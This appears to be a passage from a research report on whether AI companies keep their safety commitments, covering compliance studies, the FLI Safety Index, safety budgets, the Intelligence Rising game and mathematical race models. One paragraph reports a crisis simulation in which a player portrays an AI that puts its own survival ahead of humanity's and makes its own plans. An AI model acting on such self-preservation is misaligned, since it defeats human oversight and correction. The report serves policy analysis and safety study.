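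In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They looked only at documents the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreeing on 363 of the 480 scores (76 per cent), and the whole team then settled the disagreements. That level of agreement is only moderately good, because two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

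The average company scored 53.3 per cent, which means that it could document 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came top with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7 per cent, and Apple came last with 13.3. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
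| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about dangers | 53% |
| Test models with red teams | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

(The abstract gives 17 per cent for protecting weights. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed results but appears in the text among the companies with zero.)

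The labelling score overstates how well the companies did, because those that make no audio or images passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to give the government non-public information about their models, and only those two could show that their red teams covered every risk the White House had listed. So the companies did best where keeping the promise also helped to sell the product. This is consistent with competitive pressure, but one would expect the same of any business.

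### "Not done" and "not disclosed"

A company that scored zero may still have acted, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments, so a company that documented 16 of the 30 indicators could have met anywhere from 16 to all 30 without breaking its word. Companies also have a good reason not to publish details of how they protect model weights, since those details could help a thief. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published adequate evidence, and Wang and colleagues infer that the others could safely say more.

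One indicator measures whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Anthropic got a zero, although it employs many safety researchers and probably just hadn't published the right document. OpenAI also got a zero, but complaints from its former Superalignment team suggest a real shortage of resources. The score doesn't distinguish a lack of disclosure from a lack of resources.

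A pass can also mislead. Meta passed the indicator for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Twelve companies passed the indicator for advancing AI safety research, which does not consider how much research they did. OpenAI was one of them, despite the small share of compute that its Superalignment team reportedly received.

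It is also unclear whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices already suited the commitments better. If so, those companies may have promised largely what they were already doing, which is weak evidence of how they would treat a promise that required sacrifice. The White House set up no system to monitor the companies. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making such commitments should report six months later on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

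### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The index uses more kinds of evidence than the White House study, including news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey the institute sends to the companies. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

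The table combines the scores in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary with those from the institute's previous edition, in December 2025. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ |
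| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

The score changes among the highest-scoring companies are too small to mean much, because two reviewers left the panel between editions, one joined, and the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military work. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03. The drops at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss, at more than half a point each.

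Existential safety, meaning a company's preparation for extreme risks from future AI, has been the weakest domain in both editions. To earn an A, a company needs a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards against losing control of its systems. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes one of the reviewers, Stuart Russell, asking for much more, namely proof that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors. No AI company is close to being able to prove that. A panel with lower expectations might have given the same companies Bs and Cs, so the companies' ranking is more informative than their grades.

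### Does the publisher's position matter?

The Future of Life Institute argues for AI regulation, so it has something to gain from giving companies low grades. It campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Cumming reports that its president, Max Tegmark, used the release of the December 2025 index to accuse US companies of lobbying against binding safety standards. The institute openly describes the index as a way of "creating reputational pressure".

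As precautions, the institute uses outside reviewers and publishes the evidence it gives them. But it chooses the reviewers, and two of the seven have founded organizations that work on AI risk or regulation. It also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so nobody outside can check whether one or two severe graders pulled down the averages.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also reward cooperation with the institute. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. If reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, these two could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.14 points. That could change the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it couldn't bring Meta's score close to Google DeepMind's.

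Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes developers of open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The complaint is partly fair. One indicator, for example, rates how well a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is very hard once they have downloaded the weights. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both promised to publish one by February 2025 when they signed the Seoul commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither had done so by June 2026, and Z.ai confirmed in the survey that it had not. These are among the clearest unkept promises on AI safety, because the companies had agreed to produce a public document by a fixed date. The failures are also hard to blame on competition, since writing such a document costs very little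 compared with training a model.

### How far disclosure drives the grades

A company that publishes more should get better grades, and a simple way to measure this effect is to leave out the information-sharing domain. Averaging the letter grades for all six domains gives Anthropic 2.55, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.95. (These are slightly below the official scores, apparently because the letter grades are rounded down.) Without information sharing, the averages fall to 2.40, 1.98 and 1.80, and Meta's falls from 1.05 to 1.00. The four companies keep their order, and the gaps between them hardly change.

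Disclosure matters more in the other domains. Reviewers gave several companies an F for risk assessment because the companies had disclosed almost nothing to assess. These companies may have run no tests, or they may have run good ones and not shared the results. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

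xAI answered the survey in 2025 but not in 2026, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. Meta answered in 2026 but not in 2025, and its grade rose from D- to D+. There were also substantive reasons for both companies' overall results. Reviewers credited Meta with more testing and a more detailed safety framework, and they criticized xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children on a large scale. The published grades don't show how much each factor counted.

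A company's score can fall because it discloses less, even if its safety work hasn't changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that the transparency of the most widely used kind of AI model declined in 2025 after improving the year before. It also warns that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report, so a company that discloses more may still report inaccurately.

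Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take the top three places in both the index and the White House study. The two assessments draw on many of the same company documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

### How much goes into safety?

Neither exercise measures what share of a company's resources goes to safety. The index has no indicator for compute. The best-known estimate, the 1 to 2 per cent for Superalignment, covers one team at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. Other teams there also did safety work, so the company's total share was presumably higher.

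The most useful figure on staff is still Olson's 3.4 per cent, from 2026. The Future of Life Institute tried to get better numbers by asking each company how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI listed eight areas of work without giving a number, Anthropic linked to its teams' web pages, and Meta named its teams. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a group that works on immediate product safety. Disclosing a headcount would pose little danger, although a company might not want competitors to know the size of its teams, or might worry that critics would compare the number with its total staff.

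Published research is easier to count. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, compiled a list of papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI, and the institute extended it.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
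| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic has published the most papers, although it is much smaller than Google. OpenAI's output fell from 12 papers to 9 after it disbanded Superalignment in 2024, but a drop that small could easily be chance. The count misses some work. OpenAI told the institute that it now shares unfinished safety research on a separate blog, and a company may keep its most useful findings private. The count also gives a paper that took two people a month the same weight as one that took a large team a year. Even with these limits, xAI's count of zero throughout is hard to reconcile with Musk's warnings about AI.

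Figures are also available for some of the money companies give to outside researchers. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund that the UK AI Security Institute had created for independent alignment research. The index puts Google DeepMind's fund for outside safety researchers at $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic runs a paid fellowship and usually gives outside safety researchers $1,000 in credits to use its models. These sums are a poor guide to internal budgets, which are probably far larger.

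### What the financial filings add

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its finances, but US accounting rules require only a total for research and development, not a separate figure for safety. On the cover of the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic presents its unusual corporate structure as consistent with its commitment to safety and responsibility. Mowshowitz's ten main lessons from the prospectus include the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised and its roughly $800 billion in commitments for compute, but nothing on the size of its safety budget.

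Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic plays down to investors how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety. If he is right, the usual suspicion that AI companies exaggerate their commitment to safety may be backwards in this case. Companies have reason to stress safety to governments and profits to shareholders, so a company may spend more on safety than investors think and less than officials think. If it published a figure, it would have to give both audiences the same one.

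OpenAI's tax filings don't show how much the company invests in safety either. Its nonprofit arm, now the OpenAI Foundation, has to publish a yearly tax return, but that covers the nonprofit's own income, grants and salaries. The tax returns of the company that trains the models are private. The foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to curing disease and to what it calls AI resilience, and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. Resilience includes independent testing and basic safety research, so this could become a very large source of safety funding. But OpenAI's survey answer to the Future of Life Institute doesn't divide the money between disease and AI, and a grant from the foundation doesn't give the company's own safety researchers more chips.

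### A third of the research budget?

The best-known proposal for a minimum, by Bengio and others, is at least a third of research budgets. Every estimate above is far below that, but none is a share of a research budget. For example, if 3,000 of the 11,000 employees in Olson's count worked in research, the 373 safety staff would equal 12 per cent of the researchers, compared with 3.4 per cent of all employees.

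The same difficulty applies to compute. In Gan's illustrative company, safety gets 5 per cent of all compute but 9 per cent of research compute, because almost half of the total goes to serving customers. To give safety a third of research compute, the company would have to raise its share of the total from 5 per cent to about 18 per cent.

Deciding what counts as safety is even harder. The institute's survey separates research on future dangers from immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks and training a model on people's ratings of its answers. That training makes a model less likely to give harmful advice but also more pleasant to use, and a company would do much of it without any concern for safety. Suppose a company has 200 units of compute, half for research and half for customers. It uses 2 units to study how to control future models, 3 to test for dangerous abilities,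 and 10 to train its models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| What counts as safety | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling future models | 2% | 1% |
| The same, plus tests for dangerous abilities | 5% | 2.5% |
| The same, plus training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 15% | 7.5% |

Depending on how safety work is defined, a critic could truthfully put this company's safety share at 1 per cent while the company truthfully puts it at 15. The argument over OpenAI's promised 20 per cent was partly about which definition to use. A compulsory minimum for safety spending would give every company a reason to prefer the broadest definition, and some might meet it mostly by relabelling work they already do.

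### When safety scores measure ability

Measuring how safe models are would make it less important to know how much companies spend on safety, but in *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that many of the available tests are poor at isolating safety. They combined many models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score for general ability, then calculated how closely the results of each safety benchmark followed that score.

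Scores on many safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, closely tracked models' general capabilities. A company could improve its results on such a benchmark by training a bigger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Other benchmarks did not follow this pattern. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models tended to look more dangerous, so to improve its score, a company would have had to do something besides making its model more capable.

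Work that improves both safety and the product is still valuable, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for many purposes. The objection is to counting it as a sacrifice for safety, because a company with no interest in safety would do it too. Safety work can also make a product worse in some respects, and Stanford HAI cites research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy. Competition should mainly threaten work of that kind, along with research that benefits only later models. The most useful estimate of safety spending for judging whether competition causes the gap would therefore exclude everything the company would have done for its customers anyway. That estimate would also be the hardest to make, because it depends on what the company would have done in other circumstances.

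The index has a similar problem. Its current-harms domain uses several safety benchmarks, and its reviewers cautioned that passing them shows little more than "basic functionality".

### Policies kept apart from daily work

Sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan used the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organization's formal policies and its actual work. In a 1977 paper, *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argued that organizations such as schools and hospitals adopt formal policies partly because society expects them to. The policies bring legitimacy, which helps an organization attract money and support whether or not the policies improve its work. When a policy gets in the way, the organization often keeps it on paper and works much as before. It also avoids close inspection, which would expose the difference.

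A gap between what a company says about safety and what it invests can arise without anyone lying. The people who write a safety framework may believe all of it while managers elsewhere in the company work to meet launch dates and revenue targets.

Whistleblowing is the index's clearest example of a gap between what companies say and what they do. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't treat people who raised concerns the way their written policies said they would. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing it. The reviewers relied partly on allegations that the companies may dispute, so their findings are more evidence of a pattern than proof of each case.

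Safety frameworks provide weaker evidence. The reviewers complain that xAI has thresholds but names nobody with the authority to act on them, and that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's own Safety Advisory Group. When the Future of Life Institute asked how far the companies had put their frameworks into practice, OpenAI said implementation was in progress, Anthropic and Meta said theirs were substantially implemented, and Google DeepMind said its framework was fully implemented. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after many of its employees were already using the model. OpenAI's answers partly fit decoupling, because its policy was ahead of its practice, but a company that wanted to hide the difference would hardly have volunteered them. They could equally have come from a company that is still catching up with its own rules.

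The White House study can't detect decoupling by itself, because a company with excellent documents and poor practice would score very well. It is more useful alongside a measurement of resources. OpenAI's top score is based on evidence from 2023 and 2024, a period in which its Superalignment team was short of compute. None of the eight commitments included a promise about compute, so the two findings are compatible, and together they are what decoupling would look like from outside.

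Other evidence fits less well with the idea that companies make safety promises only to look responsible. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's old pause policy improved its defenses against jailbreaks, so at least part of the policy affected daily work. Several companies have also weakened their pause promises in public. A company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to do that, since it could have kept the old wording and ignored it.

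Decoupling could also explain the gap without a race. A company with no rivals would still want officials and the public to trust it, and could still keep its safety policies separate from its budget decisions. If competition is the main cause, safety's share of resources should shrink when a rival gets close and recover when the pressure eases. If decoupling is the main cause, the share should stay low throughout while the policies grow longer. Audited yearly figures for safety compute, based on a fixed definition, would help considerably in distinguishing the two explanations.

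## A role-play game in which companies praised safety and cut it

The person who runs a role-play game sees every team's decisions, including the secret ones, and hears what the teams tell each other, which no outsider can do with real companies. Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the race to build advanced AI, used mainly for teaching. It grew out of an exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

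### How the game works

Players form four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. A common line-up is the United States, China, Google's parent company Alphabet and the Chinese company Tencent. Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to decisions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator works out all the results at once.

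Each turn, a team takes two policy actions, which can be almost anything, such as signing a treaty, lobbying a government or hacking a rival. The players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, requires at least one action to be public, so the other can be secret. The team also divides up its "talent", which stands for researchers, data and compute. It can use talent for basic research that unlocks more powerful AI, for products that bring in money, or for safety research, and it can keep that choice secret too.

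*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version of the game in which dice decide whether research succeeds. A team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success under the briefing's rules. If a project needs one success, a company that moves three of its six units to safety lowers its chance of advancing that turn from 91 to 70 per cent.

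The most powerful technology in the game is transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team can win by developing it safely or by staying 3 points ahead of everyone else for a full turn in military power, cyber power, influence or money. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if a team deploys transformative AI without enough safety work. Even a team that has done the work usually has to roll a die at the end to find out whether its system is safe.

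### What the company teams did

In a preprint of the study, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) wrote that tech firms generally ended up in a race, "with firms emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". The journal version adds that when companies did all their research in the open, a race almost always followed. They poached each other's researchers and favored projects that would increase their research capacity.

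Companies also spent a fair amount of time convincing governments, including the rival one, that AI safety was important. They backed this up with some safety research, and sometimes set up joint safety organizations with each other or with a government.

But companies trying to reach transformative AI put most of their talent into basic research unrelated to safety. Some ignored safety until the end and then hurried to fill the gaps. Others tried to avoid paying for it alone by persuading governments to invest or to make everyone contribute. In 2019, Avin and colleagues had already listed this as a question for the game, asking how far states would "pick up the tab" for harms caused by their own companies.

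Deception was common among governments as well as companies. In most games, teams secretly used underhanded tactics while publicly criticizing others for unethical behavior. US companies went behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies, whose players tended to sit and plan their moves with the Chinese government team.

The last decision in the game was whether to deploy transformative AI. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it the option of waiting, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Players sometimes agreed to pause development earlier, before anyone had such a system, and those games often went better. As with the real companies' promises to pause, players accepted a pause more easily when the threshold was still some way off.

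Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare. When teams made one, the facilitator could ask each in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat.

### One game, turn by turn

Most of the moves in the illustrative game below come from examples in the study, but their order, the amounts of talent and the odds are hypothetical.

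| Turn | What Alphabet does in public | Talent for capabilities and products | Talent for safety | What the others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells both governments that AI safety is vital; opens research hubs abroad | 6 | 0 | Governments worry about disinformation and data privacy |
| 2 | Proposes a joint industry body for safety research | 6 | 1 | China secretly hacks Alphabet to monitor its research |
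| 3 | Signs a treaty not to advance capabilities until the safety research is complete | 8, mostly in secret | 1 | The US government is busy with an election |
| 4 | Asks the US government to pay for safety research | 9 | 1 | Global stability, which began at 7 out of 10, is down to 3 |
| 5 | Urges everyone to help with the missing safety research | 4 | 8 | China and Tencent steal enough of Alphabet's research to build their own system |

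In the first four turns, Alphabet uses 3 of its 32 units of talent for safety, or 9 per cent. In the fifth and last turn it uses 8 of 12, so someone who saw only that turn would think the company was very careful.

The late effort is also less likely to work. Suppose four safety technologies are missing and Alphabet puts two units on each. Each project has a 56 per cent chance of success, so the chance that all four succeed is about 10 per cent. If Alphabet had made the same effort in turn 4 as well, it could have retried the failed projects, raising the chance to about 41 per cent.

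The facilitator now asks whether Alphabet wants to wait. Alphabet says no because China and Tencent are ready to deploy, and both sides go ahead. Each side rolls separately for the safety of its own system, and everyone loses if either system is unsafe. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 49 per cent.

### How much of this comes from the rules?

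The game's rules probably explain much of the gap between what companies said about safety and what they did. A team can talk about safety for as long as the negotiations last, but it has only two actions and limited talent. Praising safety uses neither, while working on it slows the team down. A team can also hide its research from the governments it is talking to. The rules don't require companies to say one thing and do another, but a player who wanted to win would soon think of it.

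The victory conditions also discourage waiting. Suppose a company's system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe now and would have a 90 per cent chance after another turn, and the company has no other way to win. If *q* is the probability that a rival deploys first and ends the game, the company wins with probability 0.7 by deploying now and 0.9(1 − *q*) by waiting. It should wait only if *q* is below 22 per cent. Several teams often reached transformative AI in the same final turn, so *q* would usually have looked higher than that. A team also gains nothing by waiting if the session is about to end.

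A team also loses just the same whether a rival wins or a catastrophe happens, so a player who cares only about winning should take even a poor gamble once a rival is about to win. Real executives have much better reasons to avoid a catastrophe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game is implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is another's loss. They designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also made AI progress faster than they expected, to show players that it could be quick, and the faster pace turned out to be closer to reality than their forecasts. The race itself therefore isn't much of a discovery. The companies' statements to governments during the race are more interesting, because the players had to come up with those on their own.

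Some of the neglect could have come from free riding rather than racing. Safety research that one team publishes can help all of them, so each would prefer somebody else to do it, even if it had no fear of being overtaken. The request for government money fits both explanations.

### Who remembered what

The same three people helped design the game, ran it, interpreted their experience and wrote it up with a fourth colleague, Alexander Saeri, who hadn't run any of the games. To reduce the risk of bias, each facilitator listed observations separately, and Saeri then led a session in which the facilitators grouped the observations. But the facilitators had been exchanging experiences for years, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

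They also relied heavily on memory. They filled in a documentation form after only 17 of the 43 games (40 per cent). About a quarter of the games had a report to the client, but some of those may also have had a form. The findings on companies use phrases like "often" and "in most games" instead of counts, and a facilitator who expects companies to neglect safety is likely to remember the games in which they did.

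The finding that nobody delayed deployment is less vulnerable to this. All three facilitators care about AI safety and would probably have remembered a team that gave up a likely win to make its system safer. If about 40 teams had the choice and none waited, the true rate of waiting would probably be below about 7 per cent. That estimate assumes the games were independent, which they weren't quite, and it applies only to similar players under the same rules.

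### The players

The players were not a random sample, which partly strengthens the result. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. Many people who cared about safety therefore neglected it once they were running a pretend company, so the gap can arise even when executives care about the danger.

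But the players were supposed to behave as the real companies would. People who worry about AI risk may have a low opinion of AI companies, and some may have neglected safety because they thought Alphabet would. In that case their choices are evidence of what they believe about companies, and the incentives may have had little effect. Facilitators could ask players afterwards whether they cut safety to win or to stay in character.

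Many players also knew little about the company roles. In the first games with fixed roles, Avin and colleagues found that most people had some idea of what a US president can do and cares about, but not of what the chief executive of a technology company or the head of an AI lab can do and cares about. The portrayal of China raises the same problem. Players, mostly from Europe and the United States, usually had the Chinese government act at least as carefully on AI safety as the American one, and had the companies act less responsibly than either. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that players who portray an actor confidently do so accurately. If the game is good evidence about real AI companies, it is equally good evidence that the Chinese government is careful about AI safety.

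Four of the games were for groups from AI companies, whose members would know far more about how such companies make decisions. Unfortunately, Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report those games separately. Comparing them with the student groups' games would have been a simple test of how much the players' ignorance mattered.

### From the game to real companies

Role-play has some record of predicting decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research in which experts and novices were both very bad at forecasting how a conflict would turn out when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with each other did much better. Those researchers could check the predictions against what had happened, but nobody can do that yet for a game about transformative AI.

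Real companies also face pressures that the players didn't. The players' safety researchers couldn't resign in public, as Jan Leike did at OpenAI, and nobody could sue the players for releasing a dangerous system. OpenAI came closer to waiting than any team in the game did when it decided to slow the release of Astra. The comparison isn't exact, because Astra was not the last system anyone would ever build, and OpenAI could expect to stay in business if a rival released something first.

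Intelligence Rising shows that four teams, a valuable prize and some secrecy can be enough to make people praise safety to governments and neglect it in their own research, even without bad intentions or a long-standing company culture. The games can't show how often real companies do this, or whether competition was the reason in a particular case, such as when OpenAI withheld compute from its Superalignment team.

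### Later versions and other exercises

In 2023 the designers added a "Policy Tree" to some games, based on newer research into how governments could regulate frontier AI. The Policy Tree could well change the results. In the older games, government players struggled to think of effective policies and mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared, and teams rarely prioritized audits of the companies. If government players could choose an audit from a list, a company might find it harder to promise safety research and not do it. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the Policy Tree games out of their analysis, so they don't report whether this happened.

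A more informative experiment would change one rule at a time. For example, facilitators could let all the teams win together if the world ends up safe. If companies still neglected safety, the victory conditions would be a poor explanation for the neglect. Facilitators could also make every team's research visible to the others, and secrecy would be a good explanation if companies then stopped neglecting safety.

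The game was still in use in March 2025, with teams such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that safety could sometimes still get priority as part of a broad definition of national security. The US government's decision in 2026 to hold back models over their hacking abilities fits that observation. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge centre where much of the work began, lists leading AI laboratories among the game's users and describes planned evaluations based on surveys before and after play. These should show whether the game changes players' minds, but not whether it predicts what companies do.

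In another exercise, a person plays the AI. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, describes taking that role in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*. The simulation was based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems speed up their own development. About a dozen people took part, and each half-hour round covered a few months. Dice determined the AI's values at the start, and the roll gave Adler a character that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests. In Intelligence Rising, a company rolls a die at the end to learn whether its system is safe. With a person playing the AI, a dangerous system can make plans of its own, which makes late safety work look even riskier.

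The research organization RAND runs exercises about national crises caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers six runs of Two Moonshots, in which players advise the US president, and four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which they play senior members of the National Security Council. In both scenarios, players decide what the government should do, so the exercises don't test whether a company would keep its word. RAND could adapt the format by having players advise a company's chief executive a week before a launch, with a rival's announcement to consider and the safety tests unfinished.

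## Mathematical models of a race that trades safety for speed

In Intelligence Rising, a team loses just as much when a rival wins as when a catastrophe happens. A real company would usually prefer a rival's win to a catastrophe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a simple model to show how much that preference matters.

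### A leader and one rival

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its ability to build the AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its speed is *c* − *s*, and the fastest team wins, so any increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect these probabilities.

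A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins with a safe system, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins with a safe system. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. For a company, *e* can reflect purely commercial interests rather than hatred. If winning is worth $100 billion, coming second $30 billion and a disaster nothing, *e* is 0.7.

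Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by going just below *s* − *d*, which gives the rival a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If the rival stays out, the leader's system is safe with probability *s*, and the rival's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). So it stays out if

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

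The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its place. It therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more, which is also the answer that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the rival would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to win, which would give it a payoff of 0.3, the same as staying out. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level of 0.4 and get a payoff of 0.4, more than the 0.36 it would get by staying out.

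The formula gives the safest stable outcome, but some less safe outcomes are also stable. With the same lead and *e* = 0.4, the rival could cut its safety to 0.1 and the leader to 0.3, and neither would gain by changing its own choice alone. Teams that expect each other to cut safety can therefore end up less safe than *d*/*e*.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy follows a similar logic. The company promises to delay a dangerous model if it has a clear lead, and promises much less if it doesn't. But the mathematical model gives less support to Anthropic's argument that a careful company that stops alone lets careless ones set the pace. With *d* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.4, the leader's expected payoff from winning is 0.5. If it dropped out permanently, the rival would have no competitor and would choose complete safety, and the former leader would get 0.6, because teams in the model cut safety only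 under competitive pressure. Anthropic's argument holds only if the rival would be careless even without competition, or if other competitors are close behind it.

### More teams and more knowledge

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A team gains only 1 point by giving up all its precautions, so when *µ* is large, capability usually decides the race. When *µ* is close to 0, willingness to skip precautions decides it, and the teams take almost none.

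What the teams know also matters. They may know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. With *µ* = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
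| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lowering enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous. They suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. A merger also removes a competitor.

Adding teams raises the risk for reasons that depend on what the teams know. If every team's capability is public, how careful the leader is depends on its lead over the second team, which shrinks on average from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so each has less reason to be careful.

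The model treats all the teams as equals before the draw, but a newcomer that was far behind wouldn't shrink the leader's lead. The number of companies therefore matters less than how close the best two are. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic put much more pressure on each other than Mistral puts on either.

Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. In the top row of the table, two ignorant teams both choose complete safety, because a small cut in safety would change the winner too rarely to be worth the risk. Once they can see each other's capabilities, the leader's lead is below 1 in three quarters of races, and it has to cut safety. In the other quarter it has a comfortable lead, but the race can't become any safer because both teams already chose complete safety when they were ignorant.

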